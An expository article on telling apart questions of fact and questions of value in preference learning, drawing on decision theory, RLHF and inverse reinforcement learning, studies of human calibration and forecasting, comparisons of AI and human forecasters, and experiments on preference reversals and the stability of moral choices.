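# Asking People About Facts and Asking Them About Values in Preference Learning

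## What is the difference between a question of fact and a question of value?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from people's judgements, usually because nobody can write the goal down as a formula. Developers use it to train chatbots, and researchers have used it to teach simulated robots to move. People supply the judgements by answering questions, or by doing something that the system treats as an answer. A *fact question* is about how the world is or will be, and someone could in principle check the answer against the world. A *value question* is about what a person wants or thinks good, and the answer can't be checked against anything except people's own judgement. A *mixed question*, such as "which of these is better?", depends on the person's beliefs and values.

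A person can be wrong about the facts without being wrong about what they want, and vice versa. A system that receives only one answer combining the two has no direct way to tell which mistake the person made.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert traces the idea that decisions need both facts and values to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662. It taught that people deciding what to do should weigh the good or evil of an outcome together with its probability. Lambert credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose essay *Truth and Probability* came out in 1931, with first putting numbers on belief and preference together.

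### A patient decides on a treatment

Suppose a doctor offers a patient a treatment that works with probability *p*. A cure is worth *u* to the patient, on whatever scale the patient likes, and the side effects cost 3 on the same scale whether or not the treatment works. Staying as they are counts as zero. On average the treatment brings *p* times *u* and costs 3, so the patient should accept when

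*p* × *u* > 3.

If the treatment works half the time and a cure is worth 10, the left side is 5 and the patient should accept.

"How likely is the treatment to work?" is a question of fact, and the doctor can look up how earlier patients did. "How much is a cure worth to you?" is a question of value, and hospital records don't contain the answer. "Do you want the treatment?" is a mixed question, because the patient has to combine the probability of a cure, *p*, with its value to them, *u*.

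Suppose the patient says no. They may value a cure at 10 but wrongly believe the treatment works only one time in five, so they compare 2 with 3. Or they may know it works half the time but value a cure at only 4, which also gives 2. Both patients give the same answer, but the one with the wrong probability needs information, while the one who values a cure at 4 has made the right decision for themselves, and the doctor should accept it.

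Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived rules of this kind for medicine in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. They derived one probability of disease above which a physician should treat without further testing, and another below which the physician should neither test nor treat. The uncertainty there is about whether the patient has the disease at all. In the simplest model of this sort, the physician treats when the probability of disease is above *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With *B* = *u* − 3 and *H* = 3, the threshold is 3/*u*, which is another form of the acceptance rule above.

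The 3 is a simplification, since a real side effect also has a probability (a fact) and a badness (a value). The example holds the 3 fixed so that only *p* and *u* can vary. It also assumes that a judgement can be separated into a belief and a value, which is open to doubt.

### Dynamics, reward function and policy

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to get a high score, has names for the same ingredients. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out the usual framework. At each step the system is in some *state*, such as a position on a board, and takes an *action*, which leads to a new state. The *dynamics* are the rules, usually probabilistic, that determine which state follows from an action in the current state. The *reward function* gives each state or action a number that represents how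 much the person wants it for its own sake. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions.

| Question to the patient | Kind | In the example | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to work? | Fact | *p* | Dynamics |
| How much is a cure worth to you? | Value | *u* (and the cost of 3) | Reward function |
| Do you want it? | Mixed | Accept if *p* × *u* > 3 | Policy |

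The *expected future reward*, written *V*, is the total reward that someone anticipates from a state onward. It measures how good it is to be in that state, but it depends on beliefs about the world as well as on values. When the patient has taken the drug and been through the side effects but does not yet know the result, nothing good has happened so far, but the position is still worth *p* × *u*. A patient who was more hopeful about the drug would put it higher without wanting a cure any more. Textbooks call *V* the "value function", which is a confusing name when the subject is human values.

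Keeping the reward separate from the policy helps a system adapt when the facts change. Suppose a patient values a cure at 5 and refuses a drug that works half the time, since 2.5 is less than 3. If a new version works nine times in ten, a system that had only copied the patient's behaviour would still refuse it, while one that had learned *u* = 5 would calculate 4.5 and accept, as the patient would. In this sense, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

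### Learning from what people do and from what they pick

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the problem for optimal behaviour and begins by characterising all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir describe the inputs as the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert. In the treatment example, the learner already has *p* and watches what the patient does. If the patient accepts a drug that works half the time, *u* must be above 6. If they refuse one that works a quarter of the time, *u* must be below 12. More decisions narrow the range further. These inferences hold only if the patient had the same *p* in mind as the learner.

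Inverse reinforcement learning has also been used on language models. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a simple classifier to tell example answers from a model's own answers, using eight features that include helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and used its score as the reward. They fitted separate rewards for adult readers and children, so that the same feature could count differently for each. After the model was trained only to imitate 4,000 examples, a judge model preferred it to the original in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. The examples came from another AI model, GPT-5.1, and not from humans as the title suggests, so the reward reflects that model's habits and only indirectly what people want.

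*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from choices instead of demonstrations. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but could not perform themselves, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Their procedure had three parts, which ran at the same time:

- The system acted in its environment, and a person saw pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person marked one clip as better, called them equal, or said that they could not compare them.
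- A *reward model*, which is a model trained on people's judgements to predict how highly they would rate an output, adjusted its scores so that the clips people chose came out higher.
- Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the policy to score well on the reward model.

The contractors who compared the clips received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically took three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip. For a chatbot, people compare two written answers to the same request instead of two clips. A person paid to do this is called an *annotator*.

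Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations and comparisons can both be described as a person choosing an option, more or less sensibly, because it has high reward. A comparison presents two options, while the options in a demonstration are all the things the person could have done, which the learner has to guess. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people depart from sensible choice in systematic ways and build their preferences out of reasons and values that a single reward number does not capture.

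### Why a comparison is a mixed question

A *preference comparison* asks someone to choose the better of two answers or two stretches of behaviour. The choice can depend on beliefs about facts, even though it looks like a pure value question. Suppose one clip shows a patient taking the drug and feeling ill, and another shows a patient going home untreated. Judged only on what is in the clips, going home is better by 3. Anyone who picks the drug must be adding what they expect to happen after the clip ends, which is *V*, and *V* depends on *p*.

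Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it moving to the left edge of a grid. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will reject that clip, while someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right will prefer it. They disagree about how the grid works, though both want exactly the same thing. Similarly, a chess player who cares only about winning will often choose the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because they believe that it leads to a win. A learner that ignored this belief would infer that the person likes capturing queens. People do seem to consider what will happen after a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward models in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues had learned anticipated rewards as well as present ones.

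With a chatbot, it is less obvious where the facts are. Sun and van der Schaar explain that for a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the new state is the old text with that piece added to the end. These dynamics are certain, so nobody needs to ask a person about them. The reward is missing, and judging it involves questions of fact as well as value. An annotator who compares two pieces of medical advice has to decide whether each is true and what would happen to a reader who followed it. Those are facts about the world outside the text, which the dynamics don't cover, so they end up in the reward that the system learns.

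Even a trivial comparison can involve both fact and value. In one of Lambert's slides, an annotator compares two answers about the capital of France. One is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and has the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer answer, a choice that depends on whether they like extra detail and on whether they believe the date. Another of Lambert's examples, "Which poem is better?", is much closer to pure taste. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, a description that fits the poem question better than the one about France's capital.

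Some questions can be answered without asking a person. Wiliński and colleagues list verifiable outcomes, along with demonstrations and preference judgements, as a source of training signal. For example, a program can run a piece of code and check whether it passes its tests. The result settles a question of fact but leaves open whether anybody wanted the code.

### How to tell a good answer from a bad one

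The standard for an answer to a question of fact is *accuracy*, meaning how close the answer comes to a known truth. Judging the accuracy of a probability requires more than one case. If a doctor tells a hundred patients that their treatment has an even chance of working, and about fifty recover, the doctor's estimate was good.

Counting recoveries could not show that a patient was right to value a cure at 10. In *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, the psychologist Asher Koriat (2012) notes that preferences lack the unique criterion of accuracy that factual inferences generally have. Researchers therefore use other tests, the easiest of which is *stability*, or how often a person gives the same answer when asked again. Koriat asked 41 students to make the same 60 everyday choices, such as whether to adopt a dog or a cat, five times over two sessions a week apart. They repeated their first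 answer 97% of the time, though all but one of them changed their mind about something. But the choices were familiar and the students may well have remembered their earlier answers, so the result is weak evidence about a patient who faces a hard choice for the first time.

Another test is coherence, or whether a person's answers fit together. A patient who agrees that *p* is 0.5, says that a cure is worth 10, and still refuses the treatment has given three answers that break the acceptance rule. The conflict doesn't show which answer to change, or whether the patient cares about something the rule leaves out. Survey answers raise the same difficulty. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) cites an American survey in which 89% of people agreed with free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29% would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux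 Klan appear on public television. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other because, as Baron and Leshner say, a person can support free speech without thinking that it includes a right to television time.

Baron and Leshner define values as what people endorse on reflection, which suggests a more demanding test in which people are made to reflect to see which answers they keep. They read 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as felling an old-growth forest, and asked whether any benefit could ever justify each one. In 57% of cases the students said never. The interviewer then asked them to try to think of a benefit that would be large enough. They thought of one for about half of their "never" answers, but withdrew only about 10% of them. The withdrawn answers may have been hasty ones that the students corrected after a moment's thought. Some students may also have been deferring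 to an interviewer who had just invited them to reconsider, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

An answer to a question of fact can pass these tests of stability, coherence and agreement and still be wrong. A patient who always says that a drug works one time in five, when it works half the time, is consistent but wrong by thirty percentage points. Someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails has probabilities that add up to 100% but are false. If nine out of ten annotators prefer an answer with a false date in it, the date is still false, and the tenth may be the only one who checked. If they were choosing between poems, the tenth annotator's disagreement would only reflect different taste.

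In the last round of Koriat's study, students guessed which option most of the others would choose, which turned a question about taste into a question of fact with a correct answer. The students were more confident when their guess matched what the others guessed. On items where most of them guessed wrong, the more confident guesses were less accurate.

Questions about one's own future tastes are also questions of fact. The answer to "What will I enjoy?" is a prediction that can be checked later against what the person enjoys, though the question sounds like one of value because it is about wants. A patient asked what a cure is worth will probably picture life afterwards, such as walking without pain or going back to work, and may picture it wrongly. How it will feel to walk again is a matter of fact about the patient, but it is for the patient to decide how much that feeling should count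 against the side effects.

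## How accurately do people answer questions about how the world works?

People answer questions of fact best when they face the same kind of question often and soon learn the result. They do worst when effects build up, arrive late or compound, which is common in questions about how systems change over time. Even well-educated people get very simple questions of this kind wrong.

### Accumulation, delay and growth

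Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed 173 students in a graduate course at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each minute of half an hour. All the students had taken calculus. Two questions tested only whether they could read the graph, by asking when the most people entered and when the most left. About 95% got each right. The other two questions asked when the most people were in the store and when the fewest were. The number inside rises as long as more people are entering than leaving, so it peaks where the two lines cross, at minute 13. After that the store loses twice as many people as it had gained by then, so it is emptiest at the end. The answers need no arithmetic, yet only 44% of the students knew when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest.

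The most common mistake was to say that the store was fullest at minute 8, when arrivals most exceeded departures. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a total rises and falls with the flow into it. Students did not do significantly better when the data were cut to 12 minutes, when a table or written description replaced the graph, or when the question was about a bathtub instead of a store, though the bathtub groups were small. In another version, students who got everything right could leave a one-hour session early, but only 16% and 13% answered the two harder questions correctly at the first attempt. The same mistake affects views on climate policy. Carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising until emissions fall to the rate at which nature removes it, but most adults in earlier experiments expected the concentration to fall as soon as emissions did.

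Delays cause a different error. In the "beer game", which Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used as an experiment, players manage stocks of beer in a simulated supply chain and try to keep costs down. Beer arrives some time after a player orders it. Sterman describes a sensible order as the sum of three parts:

order = expected sales + *a* × (target stock − actual stock) + *b* × (target amount on order − actual amount on order)

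The numbers *a* and *b* set how strongly the player reacts to each gap. Suppose a shop is eight crates short and delivery takes three weeks. A player who forgets the crates already on order will order eight extra this week, then eight more in each of the next two weeks because the shelf still looks empty. The shop ends up with 24 extra crates when it needed eight. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

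The players neglected the beer that was already on its way, and their orders swung widely. Most of them blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused, which Sterman thought would make it harder for them to learn. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player how demand was distributed, and the swings persisted, which means uncertainty about customers doesn't fully explain them. But Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly with practice, so the error isn't a fixed limit on human thinking.

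People also underestimate compound growth. If 1,000 dollars earns 7% a year for 30 years, it grows to about 7,600 dollars, but someone who counts the same 70 dollars of interest each year expects 3,100. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. This is a correlation, though it is in the direction we would expect if the bias affected borrowing and saving. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* measured the bias in a representative American sample, paid people for good answers, and classed about a third of them as fully biased. A simple graphical aid did not reduce the bias.

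People can also make systematic errors about motion. Around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube. Many drew a path that kept curving, although the ball travels in a straight line.

### How sure people are

Someone who doesn't know the answer can still be useful if they know that they don't know. *Calibration* measures this. A person is well calibrated if 70% of the statements they call 70% likely are true, and likewise for every other percentage. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the experiments on calibration. In a typical question, people chose whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur and said how sure they were.

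Most people were too sure of their answers. In one study, undergraduates looked at the personality-test results of 200 hospital patients and judged whether each had come in for psychiatric or medical reasons. They were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy cases, they were slightly too cautious, getting 87% right with an average confidence of 83%. Other experiments showed the same pattern, now called the hard-easy effect, in which people lower their confidence when questions get harder, but not by enough. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether children in Europe or Asia had drawn certain pictures, 53% of the answers were right, and confident answers were no more likely to be right than doubtful ones.

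The errors are larger when people give a range for a number. Researchers asked for ranges wide enough that the true value would have only a 2% chance of falling outside, but it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time. In one experiment, 31 people could see the history of each quantity, such as eight years of consumer prices, and their ranges still missed the true value 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest past values as their range.

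Weather forecasters did much better. In 1967 and 1968, the United States Weather Bureau made more than 16,800 forecasts of rain or snow for the period just ahead. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the stated chances differed from the actual frequencies by an average of three percentage points. They suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that years of daily practice with probabilities explain this accuracy. Knowledge of a subject was not enough by itself, since psychology students were no better calibrated on psychology than on general knowledge when the two sets of questions were equally difficult.

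Some earlier forecasters had overstated the chance of rain at almost every level. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect that they were hedging, since the public minds a false forecast of rain less than rain that wasn't forecast. If so, their answers to a question of fact also reflected a judgement about which mistake is worse.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it leaves

Suppose a hundred patients guess how often a treatment works, and the truth is 50%. If their guesses scatter around 50%, typically missing by 20 points in either direction, the average of all hundred will typically miss by only two. If the guesses scatter around 20% instead, because everyone has read the same misleading article, the average will be close to 20% however many patients take part. In general, when *n* people make independent guesses, the expected squared error of their average is

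*b*² + *s*²/*n*,

where *b* is the error they share and *s* is the spread of their guesses around it. Asking more people shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone.

Much of the evidence on dynamics concerns errors that many people share. Of 173 students with calculus in the department store experiment, 54 correctly said that the store was emptiest at the end, while 51 chose the minute when departures most exceeded arrivals, so the right answer would have won a vote by three. People who ignore compounding all guess too low, so the average of a thousand of their guesses is also too low. Similarly, adding annotators would not help if they all missed the same false date.

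Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about questions that most people get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Only someone who already knows the answer can tell such a question from one that most people get right.

### What an answer key makes possible

Once the truth is known, researchers can score answers using a rule that rewards honesty. The usual one is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better.

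If 50 of 100 patients recover, a doctor who gave each one a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who gave each a 20% chance scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 on every recovery and 0.2² = 0.04 on every failure, which averages 0.34. The extra 0.09 is the square of the 30-point error (0.3²). A second doctor has a blood test that separates likely from unlikely responders. This doctor gives a 90% chance to 50 patients, of whom 45 recover, and a 10% chance to the other 50, of whom five recover, for a score of 0.09. Both doctors are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a lower, and therefore better, score by knowing more about each patient.

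The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that people get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but says *r* expects a score of

(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *r* equals *q*. Without the squaring, a person who believed 70% would do best to say 100%. No such rule can be written for "How much is a cure worth to you?", because there is no outcome to put into the formula.

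Scoring people's answers also makes it possible to give them feedback, which can improve their calibration. In a 1958 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 14 people saw their calibration results after each of five sessions, and the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy fell by 48%. In another study, feedback cut the share of true values outside people's 98% ranges from 39% to 23%, still far above the 2% expected from well-calibrated people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

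People learn slowly when told only that they are wrong. Cronin and colleagues let 32 students keep trying the department store questions and marked each attempt right or wrong. Five students correctly identified when the store was fullest on their first try, and only four of the other 27 did so on their second. By the sixth attempt, 81% had found the answer, though some may have done so by eliminating wrong ones.

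An answer key can also help decide whom to believe. In a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, experts first give ranges for quantities in their own field that the organiser can check. An expert gets more weight if the true values fall inside the ranges as often as they should and the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. The organiser then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to a question whose answer nobody knows. Unlike a plain average, this can reduce a shared error if some experts are free of it.

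Forecasting tournaments measure how accurately people predict world events. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, which entered a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions about politics and economics, and the project scored them once the outcomes were known. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly a tenth, and working in teams also helped. The top 2% of forecasters each year, whom the project called "superforecasters", stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. The project made its best pooled forecasts by giving extra weight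 to people with good records and then moving the average further from 50%, on the grounds that each person held only part of the evidence.

It takes many questions to show that someone forecasts well. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters (2025)* cites a calculation in which a forecaster whose estimates contain random noise beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. Measuring calibration takes even more data. In preliminary simulations by Lichtenstein and colleagues, a person who said 20% when the right figure was 35%, and 80% when it was 70%, could have an even chance of looking perfectly calibrated over a hundred questions.

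### People and AI models

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on standard questions. The most direct evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website where professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. The choice of forecasters to pool matters for bots as it does for people, since pooling all 274 bots did much worse than pooling the top ten, with a deficit of about 12 points.

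ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells human forecasts, had disputed earlier claims of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' Brier score that spring at 0.039 on questions from prediction markets, against 0.059 for the best AI. By July one system had moved ahead on those questions too. But the comparison still depends on a statistical adjustment, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems now answer. According to *The copier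 line*, it also relies on only 57 market questions for the human side. Metaculus avoids both the adjustment and the small number of questions.

These tests compare AI with people chosen for their accuracy. A model that is as accurate as professional forecasters is very likely more accurate than a patient or an annotator answering without preparation, at least on the kinds of question they include.

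### Where the answer key comes too late or never

Scores are a poor measure of how well people estimate the chances of rare events. If a side effect strikes one patient in a thousand and a doctor says one in a hundred, the estimate is ten times too high but worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. Checking the estimate would take data on thousands of patients. Lichtenstein and colleagues were especially worried about nuclear safety studies, which combine many ranges for how often parts fail. If each range is too narrow, the errors compound instead of cancelling out.

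People predict less accurately the further ahead they look, and they wait longer for feedback. In a factory-scheduling game that the same review describes, 32 graduate students gave ranges for events one, two or three simulated days ahead. The true value fell outside their range 7% of the time for one day, 24% for two and 32% for three. The students did not improve over 17 days of play. People forecasting the next 30 years may get no feedback while the forecast is still useful.

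People who forecast well in one field may not do so in another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. One such miss would prove little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a shared error, which pooling the same forecasters' predictions won't fix.

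Calibration is harder to interpret when people don't learn the result of one prediction before making the next. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a person without this feedback should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose ten new drugs rely on one unproven mechanism, and a doctor gives each a 70% chance of working because the mechanism has a 70% chance of being real. The doctor expects either all ten to work or all ten to fail, and neither result would match the 70% forecast. Poor calibration on those ten drugs would not show that the doctor had reasoned badly.

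Questions about the effects of an action are the hardest to score. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody sees what would have happened without it. A randomised trial can answer the question for a group of patients, but no one can run a trial of an election or a war. A *conditional forecast*, such as "If this party wins, will the economy shrink?", can be scored if the condition comes true. Alexander points out that it still doesn't isolate the effect of the action, because a weak economy might be the reason the party won. In tests about a year before that essay, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still behind the top human forecasters.

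The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to use *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to get causal questions with answers that can be checked. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The real world is harder to forecast than the game, but Alexander sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting should be different in the game.

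## How stable are people's answers about what they want?

When asked the same value question again, people usually repeat their answer if they clearly prefer one option, but do so less reliably when the choice is close. Changing the form of the question makes their answers less consistent than simply repeating it does, and people can contradict themselves across forms even if they answer each form the same way every time.

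### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced the classic contradiction with bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets that would pay about the same on average. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
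- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The safe bet pays $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Asking more for the long shot instead is called a *preference reversal*, and 127 of the 173 students did this every time they had picked the safe bet.

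Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use information differently when pricing bets than when choosing between them. A price is in dollars, so people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds, but not by enough. In the first experiment, they priced the long shots an average of $3.56 above the expected payout. A choice has no such starting point, so other features of the bet count for more. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this explanation. The relative size of the long shot's prize affected only the prices, and the amounts people could lose affected only the choices.

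Random slips could also produce contradictions, and Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether they were enough. Suppose a share *p* of the true preferences are for the safe bet, and people report the wrong preference with probability *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the safe bet comes out ahead in both tasks, and *d* the share in which the long shot does. Let *b* be the share in which people choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and *c* the share with the opposite contradiction. Then

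(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*) = (1 − 2*r*)(1 − 2*s*)

*ad* − *bc* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*r*)(1 − 2*s*)

and dividing the second line by the first leaves *p*(1 − *p*). The students' answers gave 0.295, but *p*(1 − *p*) can never be more than 0.25, which it reaches when *p* is one half. So no rate of random slips fits the data. The problem is easy to see in the raw shares, since 42.5% of cases had the safe bet chosen and the long shot priced higher, and only 3.1% had the reverse.

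All the students knew the odds, so new information about the bets doesn't explain why they contradicted themselves. But some failed to use the odds. One student priced a bet at a little under half its prize, and admitted when questioned that he hadn't been thinking about the chance of winning, which was only 7 in 36. His price was partly a mistake in applying a fact, even though he was asked only what the bet was worth to him.

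A third experiment used real money, a roulette wheel and a pricing procedure that rewarded honest prices. Fourteen students took part one at a time, answered everything three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the last one. Eleven still reversed at least some of their preferences. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic published, one student chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times but always put a higher price on the long shot. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A researcher who had repeated only the choice would have concluded that his preference was stable.

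He could lose points by acting on answers like these. If he buys the long shot for 550, swaps it for the safe bet that he prefers, and sells that for 400, he is down 150 points and owns nothing, and the trader can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this "money pump" to students who did not want to revise their answers. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed something after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt. The interviewer pushed harder each time a student held out, so some students may have changed their answers out of politeness.

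Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino customers in Las Vegas, including on bets that would lose money on average. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect came from flaws in the psychologists' experiments. They designed their own experiment to remove possible causes, such as weak incentives and confusion about the task, but the reversals remained.

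### Finding a preference or making one up

If equivalent ways of asking give different rankings, it isn't clear which one is the person's preference. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argued that people often construct their preferences while answering. He asked in what sense preferences exist if the method of asking changes their order. Simon et al. (2008) repeat a comparison from this literature, that preferences are more like something an architect builds than something an archaeologist digs up.

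Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" describes a range of possibilities. At one end, people already know what they want on any topic, and the researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, they have a few basic values and must work out what those imply for each new question. A patient may be sure about wanting less pain and more independence but never have turned those wishes into a number like *u* = 10. The patient can still give a number, but it may depend on what the doctor has just mentioned.

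Experiments with arbitrary numbers, or *anchors*, test how much such answers can change. In 2003 the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for items such as wine or a computer keyboard, then gave the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered much more. They still offered more for the better of two similar products, so the anchor changed the prices but mostly not their order. Later replications had mixed results. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects in 2012, and the original experiment probably overstates how easily an irrelevant number changes what people will pay.

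People can also fail to notice that an answer isn't theirs, which is called *choice blindness*. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) had 160 people in Sweden mark how far they agreed with moral statements on a paper form. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the marks in place. When the researchers asked people to read out and explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued for it. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of a settled view. The participants may still have had opinions to begin with, because people have good reason to trust a form they have just filled in, and someone who sees their own mark beside a statement may assume that they misremember.

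### Who should get the kidney?

Experiments with bets and prices test whether people give consistent answers to two forms of a question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, instead repeated the same question many times. They showed people pairs of invented patients who both needed a kidney and asked which one should get the only kidney available. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks.

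In the second and larger of their two studies, Boerstler and colleagues described each patient by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight category. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They chose three of the pairs so that nearly everybody would agree and three to divide opinion. In one of the divisive pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but was obese, had no dependants and had waited three years. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

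Stability here is the number of times a person chose their favourite patient in a pair, divided by the number of times they saw the pair. Their favourite is whichever patient they chose more often, so stability can't fall below 50%. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, whichever patient it was.

Among the 52 people who answered at least half the questions, answers were between 99.0% and 99.6% stable on the three easy pairs. Stability averaged 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the divisive pairs, with individuals ranging from 50% to 100%. Only five people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. The first study had 19 people and used simpler descriptions. Its answers were about 99% stable on the easy pairs and 90% to 95% stable on the others, though only one of the others really divided opinion.

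The high floor makes 86% sound better than it is. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 62% on average over ten repeats and 59% over twenty, because tosses rarely split exactly evenly. A person with 86% stability, who picks their favourite 86% of the time, would give the same answer on two separate occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). If a survey asks only once, researchers can't tell whether such a person gave their usual answer.

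Boerstler and colleagues looked for reasons people changed their answers. Haste doesn't seem to be one, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the pair described above. Mistaken clicks were rare. When a window asked people to confirm their choice on the repeated pairs, they went back less than 2% of the time. One of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as the divisive ones did, so the amount of information to compare made little difference by itself.

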